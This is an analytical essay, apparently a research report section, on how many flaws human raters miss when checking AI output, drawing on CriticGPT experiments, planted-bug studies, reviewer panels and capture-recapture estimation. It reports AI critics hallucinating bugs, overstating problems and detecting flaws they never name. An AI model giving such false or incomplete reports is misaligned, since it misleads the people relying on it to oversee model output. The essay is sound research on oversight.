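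The closest later comparison with human reviewers comes from medicine. Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news report, describes a preprint by a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California. The team built on a 2008 study in which 607 reviewers assessed three papers on clinical trials without knowing that the papers contained deliberate errors of method. The reviewers found 27% of the errors. Rust's team tested 15 language models on errors of the same kind. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96%, and the weakest found more than half. None of the models had been specially trained to assess medical papers.

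The 27% matches the catch rate for planted flaws in the 2022 summaries only by coincidence. The errors, texts and reviewers were all different, and people had written the medical papers, so the result is weak evidence of how well anyone checks a model's work. The comparison also favours the models, which can draw on guidelines for clinical trials that did not all exist in 2008. The 2008 study did not ask its reviewers to list every error, so a reviewer who had found one good reason to reject a paper could reasonably stop there. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, called the comparison somewhat unfair because a language model won't stop looking at that point.

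## Checking whether the flaws and the reviewers were typical

The estimate that contractors missed at least 70% of the inserted bugs comes from one set of bugs and one group of people. Raters see different errors in their ordinary work and may check answers under different conditions. The estimate is too high for ordinary work if the inserted bugs were harder to find than usual, and too low if the contractors were more careful than usual.

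### Bugs chosen to be subtle

The miss rate for inserted bugs probably overstates how much reviewers usually miss. McAleese and colleagues compared inserted bugs with bugs that raters had already found in ChatGPT's answers. When a program contained one of the already detected bugs, reviewers more often wrote a critique that covered every clear and severe problem. The inserted bugs were also more severe on average. Severe bugs aren't necessarily harder to see, so the inserted bugs' higher miss rate comes mainly from their subtlety, while their severity makes each miss more serious.

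The inserted bugs were subtle partly because a critic had to miss each one in at least one of three attempts. This rule puts the critic at a disadvantage, because it excludes bugs that the critic finds every time. It probably also makes the bugs harder for people, because the research team found them harder too, which suggests that critics and people tend to struggle with the same bugs.

Suppose that half of the bugs contractors think of are easy and half are hard. The critic catches 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones, while reviewers catch 60% and 20%. Overall, the critic catches 70% and reviewers catch 40%. An easy bug has a 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, chance of passing the rule, and a hard one has a 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, chance, so about three quarters of the bugs that pass are hard. Of all the bugs that pass, the critic catches 59% and reviewers catch 29%. The critic's lead is still 30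 percentage points, but the reviewers' miss rate rises from 60% to 71%.

These invented figures show how a comparison between critic and reviewers can be fair even when the miss rate is higher than it would be in ordinary work. OpenAI did not enforce the rule strictly, which would weaken the effect, but contractors may have replaced rejected bugs with trickier ones, which would strengthen it.

OpenAI had trained CriticGPT on the same kind of bugs, which may have widened its lead over the reviewers. ChatGPT had no such training, so its results better show how a critic compares with people when neither has a special advantage. The reviewers' miss rate is the same in both comparisons.

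Some reviewers may also have known what to look for because they had planted bugs in earlier tasks. OpenAI used one pool of contractors to write and rate critiques, and contractors who inserted bugs also rated critiques. In addition, every program in the tests contained a known bug, whereas McAleese and colleagues note that many ordinary answers have no severe problem. A reviewer who noticed this pattern would have had more reason than an ordinary rater to keep looking. The measured miss rate could therefore be too low, though probably not by enough to cancel the effect of choosing subtle bugs.

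### Bugs that someone had already found

The already detected bugs have the opposite bias. They are natural errors, but each is in the set only because a rater noticed it. The researchers kept cases with good descriptions, which probably also favoured bugs that are easy to explain.

In the invented example, reviewers catch 60% of easy bugs and 20% of hard ones. If one reviewer checks an equal number of each, three quarters of the bugs she finds are easy. A second reviewer who sees only those bugs catches 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20%, or 50%, although she would have caught only 40% of the full set. More generally, if p is the chance that a reviewer catches a given bug, her catch rate on bugs that someone else has already caught is

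average of p² / average of p = average of p + (variance of p / average of p).

If all bugs are equally hard to find, the variance is zero and there is no bias. The more the bugs differ in difficulty, the more a set of already detected bugs overstates the share of all bugs that the next reviewer would find.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of automated code reviewers, shows a difference of this kind with real bugs. It contains 1,000 changes to open-source programs, each with a bug that people eventually confirmed. A human reviewer caught the bug before the project accepted the change in half of the cases, and people found it only afterwards in the rest. The best AI agent caught 79.6% of the bugs that reviewers had caught in time and 64.2% of the others. All ten models did worse on the bugs found late, by 15 to 23 percentage points.

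Difficulty may not explain all of that difference. Users often discover late bugs by running the program, and some of these bugs may be almost impossible to see in the code. Still, the difference suggests that performance on bugs that reviewers found may not predict performance on the ones they missed. Yang and colleagues sampled 500 bugs of each kind, so their statement that humans alone catch 50% of the bugs in the benchmark reflects that design and is not an estimate of the human catch rate.

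Selection can change the kinds of bug in a set as well as their difficulty. *PROBE* (2026) compares the bugs that AI coding agents report with those that software maintainers later fixed. The maintainers' list contained more cases where the program visibly failed or didn't match its description. The agents were more likely to report faulty logic that caused subtly wrong behavior. In a follow-up check, 84% of the agents' findings outside the maintainers' list were judged correct, compared with 96% of those on it. If that check is reliable, a list of bugs that people noticed and fixed leaves out many real ones, and some kinds more than others.

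### Natural errors that nobody has caught

To judge how reliable ordinary ratings are, we would need to know about the errors a model makes by itself that raters overlook. Neither of OpenAI's main sets contains such errors, because people added the inserted bugs and had already found the detected ones. The table continues the invented example to show how much this could matter.

| Bugs in the set | Share that are hard | Reviewers' miss rate |
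|---|---|---|
| All bugs | 50% | 60% |
| Bugs that pass the one-in-three rule | 76% | 71% |
| Bugs that one reviewer has already caught | 25% | 50% |
| Bugs that one reviewer has already missed | 67% | 67% |

The same reviewers miss 50% to 71% of bugs, depending only on how the researcher chose the bugs. The miss rate for ordinary work is the 60% in the first row. Measuring it requires a sample of natural errors chosen regardless of whether a reviewer noticed them.

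Automatic tests can supply such a sample for some tasks. McAleese and colleagues tried this with competition programming problems, where a set of tests determines whether a solution is correct. They showed contractors one ChatGPT solution that passed and one that failed, and gave them 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. Accuracy fell sharply as the problems became harder. But the researchers had to generate many solutions to find pairs difficult enough to be useful, so these were not typical answers either. A contractor can also pick the right solution by guessing, or by recognising the correct one without finding the flaw in the other, so the results don't give a catch rate.

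Wen and colleagues' test on long passages came closer, because they knew which answers were wrong whether or not a person had objected. But they measured miss rates per answer rather than per flaw, and their reviewers were hurried.

Experts also overlook natural errors. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a checker based on GPT-5 that looked for mistakes, such as wrong formulas or miscalculated results, in AI papers published at leading conferences or in a leading journal. Human experts examined 316 of its findings and confirmed 263. But the study can't show what share of mistakes reviewers miss, because it didn't count the ones they had caught before publication or the ones the checker missed.

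OpenAI's one test on natural errors from ordinary rating work used answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". A version of CriticGPT without the search step critiqued each answer, and when it reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer with the critique in front of them. In 24% of these cases, they confirmed a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate exercise without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of the answers that a first had called flawless. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, while the 6% seems to cover flawless-rated answers in general. McAleese and colleagues don't report what share the critic flagged. If it flagged a quarter, the confirmed problems would amount to 6% of all the answers it read, no more than second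 contractors found without critiques. If it flagged half, they would amount to 12%. The test gives no miss rate, because nobody rechecked the answers in which the critic reported no problem. It does show that raters had overlooked hundreds of substantial problems, mostly in non-code answers, which CriticGPT had not been trained to criticise.

McAleese and colleagues also used short pieces of code in a single block and did not study bugs that extend over many lines or several files. Yang and colleagues found that AI agents were less likely to catch a bug in a larger change, and they cite earlier research in which people also reviewed larger changes less effectively. A miss rate from short programs may therefore understate the share of bugs that reviewers miss in the work of current coding agents, even if the bugs in the short programs were harder than average.

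### Typical people doing an unusual task

The contractors were typical of the people who rated ChatGPT's answers, because they came from the same pool, but their task was different. A rater usually picks the best of several answers, while these contractors wrote critiques and took a median of about fifty minutes on each. McAleese and colleagues do not say how long an ordinary rating took or how much the contractors earned, so it is hard to judge whether pay gave them a reason to hurry. If ordinary ratings are quicker, raters probably miss more bugs of the same difficulty than the contractors did.

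A contractor who spends fifty minutes reviewing a short program is much more thorough than many of the people who accept AI-written code in open-source projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 changes that AI agents had proposed to projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and found no review for 61% of them. Other AI agents were the only reviewers for most of the rest, and people took part in reviewing about 16% of all the changes. Some of these people only gave an agent an instruction, while others may have read a change without leaving a comment.

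Reviewers can spend longer on code without reading it more closely. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed short Python files. Some passages were labelled as written by a language model, although people had written all the code. Reviewers spent longer looking at the labelled passages, up to 60% longer when the code was more complex, but their eyes moved in steps of about the same length. The researchers treat shorter steps as a sign of more detailed inspection, so they conclude that thoroughness did not change. They planted faults in the files but chose not to score whether people found them, so the study gives no catch rate.

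In the training data for CriticGPT, the contractors' critiques averaged about 126 tokens, or roughly 95 words, while model critiques averaged about 226 tokens for unmodified answers and 310 for answers with inserted bugs. The 126 tokens are almost certainly the length of a description of one known bug, not of an unaided review. Dividing the totals by the averages gives about one human critique and three model critiques for each answer with an inserted bug. That matches the training procedure, in which a contractor rated her own description of the bug alongside three critiques from models. The averages are therefore poor evidence that unaided reviewers wrote less than half as much as the critics.

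McAleese and colleagues say that unaided reviewers made fewer comments than assisted ones, which alone can lower a catch rate. Yang and colleagues' results show how large this effect can be. Their best agent ranked its findings by severity, and its top finding identified the known bug in 48.3% of the cases where a human reviewer had caught it in time. Counting the top five findings from the same reviews raised this to 79.6%, and counting the top ten raised it to 86.0%. Comparing a contractor who stops after one or two comments with a critic that makes four therefore partly measures how many comments each makes.

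### A test with ordinary faults and professional developers

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested unaided reviewers on faults that no critic had screened. They injected 48 faults into 12 Java or Python programs of 75 to 528 lines. They avoided faults that reviewers would spot very easily, such as crashes, but chose programs that need no specialist knowledge. The 29 participants had a median of ten years' programming experience, and all had worked as professional developers.

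In the 24 reviews without automated help, developers found a median of 50% of the injected faults and took a median of 37 minutes. Their miss rate was therefore about 20 percentage points below the lowest estimate for OpenAI's contractors. We would expect this gap if the one-in-three rule and unfamiliar Python libraries had made OpenAI's task harder.

The two results measure somewhat different things, though. Depending on the language, 64% to 78% of the injected faults, such as duplicated code and misleading documentation, made a program harder to maintain without making it give wrong results. Many of these would not count as bugs in a test of ChatGPT's answers. The 50% is also a median of the percentages for individual reviews. Some programs contained only one or two faults, so a single miss could change a reviewer's score a lot. With only 24 reviews, the true figure could be well above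 or below half.

Even so, poor reviewers or unusually tricky bugs are unlikely to fully explain the contractors' result. In the study, experienced developers missed about half of the injected faults in small programs that they could run and test. In another 24 reviews, developers started from ChatGPT's comments. Of all 48 reviews, only 12 covered every injected fault.

### Do reviewers lack the ability or the effort?

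One objection to the OpenAI result is that it measures how hard the contractors tried rather than what they could find. People who are paid to review one program after another may stop once they have enough to justify a rating. On this view, the critic does better because it keeps going, and the contractors could close much of the gap if they had a reason to do the same. The researchers' own ranking of the causes gives this some support, since it places short reviews ahead of missing knowledge.

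Experiments on security flaws provide better evidence, because they change what reviewers look for without changing their knowledge. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them experienced developers, to review a change containing two vulnerabilities, an error message that revealed sensitive information and a weak method of encryption. Participants who were told that the researchers were interested in security were eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability as those who received no special instructions. Adding a checklist did not significantly improve the result, even when the researchers had tailored it to the vulnerabilities in the code.

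Telling reviewers to think about security doesn't teach them how encryption works, so the most plausible reading is that many knew enough to recognise the problems but were looking for something else. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) supports this. The researchers prompted reviewers who had missed a vulnerability to reconsider their review of the same code. Most reviewers could recognise SQL injection, a well-known attack in which someone types database commands into an input field. One participant said of the second review, "I was actively looking for security flaws", and explained that the first had focused on whether the code was correct.

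The prompt helped less when the flaw was less familiar, such as a program failing to check a quantity that the user enters, so inattention can't explain every miss. The experiments also gave reviewers a hint that an ordinary rater doesn't get. A contractor checking a ChatGPT answer has to look for wrong results, security flaws and misread instructions, among other things, and telling her to focus on one might make her miss more of the others.

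Hiring experts doesn't remove the problem of effort either. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged AI-written reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. One review reported a fault in a paper's code that, if real, made the core data wrong. The scientist assessing the review commented that a human reviewer "would not open up the raw code" to find it. *FLAWS* (2025) cites controlled studies in which expert reviewers missed major errors and still recommended publication. Tufano and colleagues found no significant link between years of programming experience and the chance of finding an injected fault, but their sample was too small to rule out a link.

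In reply to the objection, McAleese and colleagues can point out that the contractors were the people whose work trained ChatGPT and CriticGPT. If a rater overlooks a bug, the reward model receives the same misleading rating whether she lacked the knowledge to find it or stopped looking too soon. A test of how many flaws get through the process OpenAI was using should therefore count those missed through lack of effort. Excluding them would give a miss rate for an ideal reviewer who wasn't doing the work.

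The reply is convincing, but it doesn't support every conclusion in the paper. McAleese and colleagues also write that typical people can no longer consistently evaluate models' output without help, and that human intelligence, unlike that of models, will not improve. That is a claim about ability, and only a trial with better-matched and better-motivated reviewers could test it.

### What a panel of reviewers would change

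A developer could also have several people review each answer. If three reviewers each miss 70% of the flaws and their misses are independent, together they miss about 34% (0.7³). Three contractors as good as the original ones would then catch about two thirds of the flaws, but at fifty minutes each, their reviews would take two and a half hours per program.

Independence is a strong assumption, because some flaws are hard for everyone to find. If each reviewer instead misses 45% of one half of the flaws and 95% of the other half, her overall miss rate is still 70%, but additional reviewers help much less.

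| Number of reviewers | Joint miss rate if all flaws are equally hard | Joint miss rate if half are much harder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 49% | 55% |
| 3 | 34% | 47% |
| 5 | 17% | 40% |

To get the joint miss rate below 10%, the developer would need seven reviewers if all flaws were equally hard to find, but 32 if half were much harder. If every reviewer missed exactly the same flaws, the rate would stay at 70% no matter how many the developer hired. A panel's miss rate therefore can't be predicted from one reviewer's miss rate alone.

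The calculation also assumes that the panel combines its findings, so a bug is caught if any one reviewer notices it. A panel that votes can do worse than a single reviewer. If each of three independent reviewers has a 30% chance of noticing a bug, the chance that at least two notice it is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or about 22%. To combine their findings, reviewers would have to read one another's comments before deciding on a rating, and someone would have to check whether each comment was right.

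Tufano and colleagues' results give some reason to think that combining reviews helps. Developers working without automated help varied considerably in which lines they commented on. In one Java program, three developers raised eight issues in places that only one of them mentioned. Some of these issues may have been trivial, so the results don't show how many additional important faults a panel would find.

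Litvak gives a clearer measure of the benefit of combining AI systems' findings, because he planted all 100 errors himself. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper without adding anything false. People may also have trouble noticing omissions. In the 2022 experiment, neither reviewer of the summary about the Isle of Man Treasury noticed the missing sentence.

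## Estimating the flaws that both the reviewer and the critic missed

No system caught the seven omissions in Litvak's test, and he could count them only because he had planted them himself. When flaws occur naturally, a researcher has one list of findings from an unaided reviewer and another from a critic, and has to estimate how many flaws both missed.

The overlap between the reviewer's and the critic's lists of flaws helps us estimate how many flaws both missed. They probably missed few if the reviewer found most of the flaws that the critic found, and many if the lists have almost nothing in common.

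### Estimating a total from two lists

Biologists count animals in the same way, using a method called capture-recapture. They catch some, mark and release them, and later make a second catch. If a quarter of the animals in the second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about a quarter of the population.

Suppose that A finds a flaws, B finds b flaws, and m flaws are on both lists. A has then found m/b of B's flaws. If B's flaws are typical, A has found about the same share of all N flaws:

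a / N ≈ m / b, so N ≈ (a × b) / m

The Lincoln-Petersen estimate of the number of flaws that both the reviewer and the critic missed is (found only by the reviewer × found only by the critic) / found by both. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) derives it from a two-by-two table in which one cell is unknown.

In the invented batch of 40 flaws, the reviewer found 12, the critic found 26, and 9 were on both lists. The estimated total is 12 × 26 / 9, or about 35. The two lists contain 29 different flaws, so the estimate implies that both missed about 6, but they actually missed 11. The reviewer found 9 of the 26 flaws the critic found, which gives an estimated miss rate of 65%. The true rate is 70%. Treating the 29 known flaws as the total would give 59%, so the 65% estimate is closer but still too low.

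The 65% is the share of the critic's real findings that the reviewer missed, 17 out of 26. This estimate uses the critic's list in place of a list of reference flaws, so it is accurate only to the extent that the flaws the critic found are typical of those the reviewer finds and misses.

### What has to be true for the estimate to work

The reviewer and the critic must work independently. A reviewer who has read the critic's comments will repeat some of them, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimated total.

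The estimate also requires all the flaws to be equally easy to find for at least one of the reviewer and the critic. If the reviewer has a 30% chance of catching each flaw, the reviewer will catch about 30% of the flaws on the critic's list, even if the critic finds some flaws more readily than others.

Finally, the estimate depends on matching the findings correctly. The reviewer may describe a bug's cause and the critic its symptom. If the researcher counts these as two bugs, the overlap is too small and the estimate too high. A single mistake matters a lot when the overlap is only nine. With eight matches the estimated total would be 39, and with ten it would be 31. False claims also distort the estimate. Four hallucinated bugs on the critic's list would raise it to 12 × 30 / 9 = 40, which matches the true total only by coincidence.

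### Why the estimate usually falls short

The most common problem is that some flaws are easy for everyone to find and others are hard. The next table divides the invented batch into easy and hard flaws.

| | Flaws | Reviewer found | Critic found | Both found | Neither found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy** | 20 | 10 | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| **Hard** | 20 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| **All** | 40 | 12 | 26 | 9 | 11 |

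Within each row, the reviewer and the critic find flaws independently. The reviewer catches half of all the easy flaws and half of the easy flaws that the critic caught. For hard flaws, both shares are a tenth. The formula is therefore correct when applied to each row separately, giving 10 × 16 / 8 = 20 easy flaws and 2 × 10 / 1 = 20 hard ones. The error appears only when the rows are combined. Easy flaws make up half of the batch but 16 of the critic's 26 findings, so the reviewer catches a larger share of the critic's findings than of the whole batch.

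If p is the reviewer's chance of catching a given flaw and q is the critic's, the estimate is on average about

N / (1 + covariance of p and q / (average of p × average of q)).

The covariance is positive if flaws that are easy for the reviewer to find also tend to be easy for the critic to find. Here the fraction is 0.03 / (0.3 × 0.65), or about 0.15, and 40 / 1.15 is about 35.

Estimating easy and hard flaws separately would remove the bias, but the researcher would have to know which flaws are hard. The counts would also be very small, with only one hard flaw on both lists. If there had been two, the estimate for hard flaws would have dropped from 20 to 10, and if there had been none, the formula would have divided by zero.

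The opposite error occurs if the reviewer and the critic are good at finding different kinds of flaws. Suppose that 20 of the flaws are misread instructions and 20 are security holes. The reviewer finds 10 of the first kind and 2 of the second, and the critic finds 10 and 16. Their totals are still 12 and 26, but on average only 6.6 flaws are on both lists. The estimated total rises to 47 and the reviewer's estimated miss rate to 75%, both too high.

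Both effects probably occur when a person and a model check the same work. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, AI agents did worse on the bugs that human reviewers had let through, which suggests that people and models find similar bugs hard to catch. In *PROBE*, agents and maintainers tended to report different kinds of bug. The errors might cancel out, but nobody can tell from the two lists alone whether they do.

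### Tests on software with known defects

Engineers have used this method on software for half a century. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) reports that Mills proposed in 1972 that teams plant errors in a program before testing it. Suppose planted and natural errors are equally easy to find, and testers find 6 of 20 planted errors and 15 natural ones. Then they have found about 30% of the natural errors, and the program had about 50. Others objected that planted errors are much easier to find, which would make the estimate too low. Bugs planted to be subtle, like those in OpenAI's 2024 experiment, would make it too high. In 1973, Basin used a second tester's findings in place of the planted errors.

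*Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) dates the method's first use in software inspection to 1992. In an inspection, several people separately read a document or program and look for defects. Eick and colleagues at Bell Labs, who first applied the method, did not know how many defects their documents contained. They asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible, and the inspectors thought they did. This is weak support, because inspectors who had all missed the same defects would also have found a low estimate plausible.

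Briand and colleagues ran a better test, using documents with known defects. Professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center had inspected eight software requirements documents, each with 15 to 29 defects. Six to eight people had read each document, so the researchers could form 139 pairs of inspectors and compare each pair's estimate with the actual number of defects. The median estimate from the two-list formula was 45% too low. In 27 pairs, the two inspectors found no defects in common, so the formula gave no estimate.

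A shortfall of 45% is much larger than the 13% in the invented batch. If the same shortfall applied to an estimate of 35 flaws, the true total would be about 63 and the reviewer's miss rate 81%, not 65%. A researcher can't simply correct for the shortfall. Briand and colleagues tried multiplying each estimate by a constant based on the other documents, but for pairs of inspectors this roughly tripled the variance of the two-list estimates. Estimates that had been severely low were still too low, and others became too high.

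The estimates improved with more inspectors. For four or more, Briand and colleagues recommend a method that allows for some defects being harder to find than others, but with three inspectors its median estimate was about 28% too low. The estimates were worst with two inspectors, and one unaided reviewer plus one critic makes only two. However, the NASA pairs were both people, and a person and a model may have fewer strengths and weaknesses in common. The 45% figure is therefore a reason for caution about estimates that use critics, but it shouldn't be used to correct them.

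El-Emam and Laitenberger are more optimistic about estimates from two inspectors. They simulated 48 combinations of inspectors and defects, with 30 defects in each document, and recommend Chapman's small-sample variant of the formula, which adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result. For the invented batch it gives 13 × 27 / 10 − 1, or about 34, so it doesn't remove the bias caused by easy and hard flaws. In one of their harsher combinations, 20 of the 30 defects are hard, and each inspector catches 45% of the easy defects and 5% of the hard ones. The ordinary formula would then typically estimate a total of about 15 defects.

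They are optimistic because they judge an estimate by whether it leads to the right decision about inspecting the document again. In their example, inspectors have found 20 of 30 defects, and the company requires them to find at least 57%. An estimate of 24 defects in total is wrong but still leads to the correct decision to stop. However, it implies that the inspectors missed 17% of the defects, when they actually missed 33%.

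A researcher could try the method on critics using the 2022 summaries. Saunders and colleagues published both the critic's comments and the reviewers' critiques, so she could match the critic's comments on the model's own summaries with those of unaided reviewers. She would first have to remove the invalid comments, and the resulting estimate would probably still be too low.

### Flaws that a critic shares with the model it checks

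A critic's misses may be related to the errors in the answer as well as to the reviewer's misses. In the 2022 experiment, one model both wrote the answers and critiqued them. Saunders and colleagues expected that any mistake the model "knows about" when answering, it would also know about as a critic. But if it made a mistake because it lacked some piece of knowledge, it would lack that knowledge as a critic too. The same concern applies to CriticGPT and ChatGPT, which started from the same model.

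Self-criticism can still be useful, because recognising an error is often easier than avoiding it. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were better at criticising their own answers, even though those answers were harder to criticise. But people judged whether the critiques were helpful, so the test provides little evidence about errors that neither the model nor the judges could recognise.

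Capture-recapture can't detect such errors either. If the invented batch contained another ten flaws that neither the reviewer nor the critic could find, both lists and the estimate of 35 would stay the same, but the true total would be 50 and the reviewer's miss rate 76%. Flaws that only the critic can't find distort the estimate less. If the reviewer catches them as often as the others, the estimate remains correct on average.

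### How much several critics miss together

Several critics, like several reviewers, help only if they miss different flaws. Tests with errors planted in scientific papers show how far they do.

Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields, including false claims, faulty reasoning and altered equations. They tested six language models in the same review system, which checks a paper passage by passage while keeping a running summary. The best model, GPT-5.5, caught 71.6% of the errors, and the second best, Claude Opus 4.7, 68.1%. Together, the six models missed 16.7% of the errors, whereas the best two alone would have missed only about 9% (0.284 × 0.319) if their misses had been independent.

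Capture-recapture would also have underestimated how many errors the two best models missed. They caught 71.6% and 68.1% of the errors, and together they can't have caught more than the 83.3% that all six models caught, so they must have overlapped on at least 71.6 + 68.1 − 83.3 = 56.4% of the errors. Capture-recapture would therefore have put the total at no more than 86% of the true number, and GPT-5.5's miss rate at no more than 17%, when it was actually 28%.

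Litvak's systems were more varied and complemented each other better. Together they caught 93% of the errors, while the best one caught 71%. Even so, their misses were not independent. The best systems from each of the five companies caught 71%, 60%, 57%, 42% and 30%. If their misses had been independent, all five would have missed the same error about twice in 100, but at least seven errors were missed by all five. The two commercial review tools don't disclose which models they use, so they may also rely on the other companies' models.

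Running one critic repeatedly is a poor substitute for using different ones. Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times on the same papers and found no additional errors, though he did not try settings that would make the output more varied. If a critic finds the same 71 of 100 errors in two runs, the capture-recapture estimate of the total is 71 × 71 / 71 = 71, which leaves out the 29 errors it missed.

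Combining different critics improves the estimate of a human reviewer's miss rate because it adds harder flaws to the list. In the invented batch, if a group of critics found 19 of the easy flaws and 17 of the hard ones, its list would contain 36 flaws. The reviewer would have caught about 11 of these, for an estimated miss rate of 69%, close to the true 70%. This works only if the group finds nearly every kind of flaw.

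Litvak suggests a correction based on kinds of error. If systems catch only 10% of a certain kind in tests with planted errors, a researcher could multiply the number they report in real papers by ten. He notes that this fails for kinds that no system catches, because multiplying zero reports still gives zero. In one paper, he removed the preregistration details and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without these, readers can't rule out that the authors selected convenient results. No system flagged the omission, although Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would. His miss rates also depend on how hard he made the errors to find. The models caught nearly all of the errors in his first version, so he replaced them with subtler ones.

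### Blind spots that come from missing information

Critics sometimes all miss the same flaw simply because none of them looked at the necessary source. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning and tested twelve review systems. On the astrophysics papers, one system caught 91.1% of the numerical errors by writing and running short programs to check the numbers, but it caught only 26.7% of the errors in what papers said about earlier work. Ten of the other systems did no better on these citation errors.

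The exception was Skepthical, the researchers' own system, which has to retrieve the cited papers and compare them with the claims, and which caught 46.7%. The system that had run its own numerical checks could also download papers, but nothing required it to. Critics therefore miss some flaws because they don't look in the right place, not because they can't understand them, much like the human reviewers who knew how to recognise a vulnerability but weren't looking for one.

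On the machine-learning papers, three systems that were not required to use retrieval caught 57.8% to 60.0% of the citation errors, slightly more than Skepthical's 53.3%. Zubeldia and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned that literature better. So which flaws a critic misses depends on the subject as well as the type of error, and critics' lists of flaws may be far more complete for familiar material than for obscure material.

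The review procedure also affects how many flaws a critic finds. Nguyen and colleagues' passage-by-passage system detected 68.4% of cases of faulty reasoning, compared with 36.8% for a single request to review the whole paper. Faulty reasoning often involves passages that are far apart, and the system's running summary makes them easier to compare. The same models may therefore find a flaw under one procedure that they all miss under another.

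### Recognising a bad answer without naming the flaw

A critic may also pick up some sign that an answer is bad without writing a comment that explains why. To look for this, Saunders and colleagues had their model write two answers to the same question, then chose between them in two ways. In the first, the model scored how likely each answer was to contain a flaw, and the researchers kept the one it scored as less likely to be flawed. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each answer, people judged whether the critique was valid and how serious the problem was, and the researchers kept the answer with the less serious problem.

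If the critiques had contained everything the scores were based on, choosing answers by critique should have worked at least as well as choosing them by score. Choosing by critique even had an advantage, because people discarded the model's bad guesses. For summaries, however, choosing by score gave better answers, and the difference was about the same for small and large models.

Among the artificial tasks, scores also did better than critiques on a logic puzzle in which the model had to make every part of a formula true and a critique had to name a false part. Critiques did better on six-digit addition, where they had to name a wrong digit, and on multiple-choice reading questions, where they had to name a wrong answer and correct it. The gap between the flaws a model can detect and those its critiques report seems to depend on the task.

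A good score doesn't prove that the model found a particular flaw. Saunders and colleagues note that it might instead have recognised the style of a contractor whose answers tended to be poor. People also judged the quality of the summaries, and the researchers warn that these judges may have systematically missed some kinds of flaw. The models date from 2022 and learned to write critiques by imitating people, so newer critics may describe more of the flaws they detect.

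Still, the result is a reason to treat a critic's findings as an undercount. If the critic suspects a flaw but doesn't name it, no one can show that the reviewer missed it. In the invented batch, the critic found 17 of the 28 flaws the reviewer missed. The other 11 might include flaws in answers that the critic would have scored as poor. Capture-recapture would account for these only if the reviewer found them as easily as the rest, which seems unlikely if they are hard to put into words.

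The model's scores could help to find some of the flaws that both missed. A researcher could ask an expert with plenty of time to check the answers that the model scores as flawed but that neither the model nor the reviewer has criticised. To estimate how many flaws the scores don't reveal, she would also need the expert to check a random sample of the remaining answers.

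## Separating real findings from invented bugs and nitpicks

An AI critic's list of flaws shows what a human reviewer missed only if the flaws are real. A careful reviewer would not have reported a hallucinated bug, so it looks just like a flaw the reviewer overlooked. Someone therefore has to check each claim on the list.

### Sound, overstated and invented comments

McAleese and colleagues print several of CriticGPT's critiques in an appendix. Two of them concern the same task, writing one Python function to encrypt a string and another to decrypt it. In one answer, the decrypting function returned raw bytes instead of text, and CriticGPT pointed this out. The finding is correct and takes a minute to confirm. If a user encrypts "hello" and then decrypts it, the result does not equal "hello" in Python.

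CriticGPT also flagged the encrypting function's lack of error handling for messages that aren't strings. According to the question, the message would be a string, so this is a nitpick at most.

CriticGPT's critique of the function that opens files only inside "/safedir" includes an overstated warning that printing an error message could expose sensitive details. That can matter on a public server, but this function only prints to the screen of whoever runs it.

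One comment on the other encryption answer probably reports a hallucinated bug. The program imported its encryption tools under the name `Crypto`, and CriticGPT commented that the library's preferred name is `Cryptodome` and that the program risked a clash with an older, insecure library. McAleese and colleagues state that at least one comment on this answer is hallucinated, but they don't identify it. The only other substantial comment, about the discarded tag, is correct. The library comes in two packages, one for each name, and the program used the right name for its package. A programmer who followed the advice without installing the other package would get an error. The clash can occur only on a computer that also has the older library.

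An adjudicator can't identify the invented bug from its wording, which is as specific and confident as the valid comment's. The claim is also partly true, and the adjudicator has to know how the library is packaged to reject it.

A sound comment can also contain a mistake. CriticGPT's main comment on "/safedir" was right that a user could get around the test with a symbolic link, a file that points to another location. The first fix in the comment deals with similar folder names but not links. An adjudicator giving the comment a single verdict must decide how much the faulty advice matters.

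### How often critics make false or trivial claims

In the 2024 experiment, model critiques contained nitpicks and hallucinated bugs much more often than human critiques. Training helped, and CriticGPT's rates were substantially lower than ChatGPT's, but McAleese and colleagues still call the absolute rate "quite high". They show the rates only in a bar chart.

These rates count critiques rather than individual claims. Contractors scored each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it contained at least one nitpick and, separately, at least one "fake problem", with 4 meaning unsure. A critique with more comments is more likely to contain at least one of either. If one comment in five were invented, a critique with a single comment would have a 20% chance of containing an invented bug, and a critique with four would have a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴). Unaided reviewers made fewer comments, so length could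 explain part of the difference between people and models. Counting by critique also means that nobody can calculate CriticGPT's precision from these rates.

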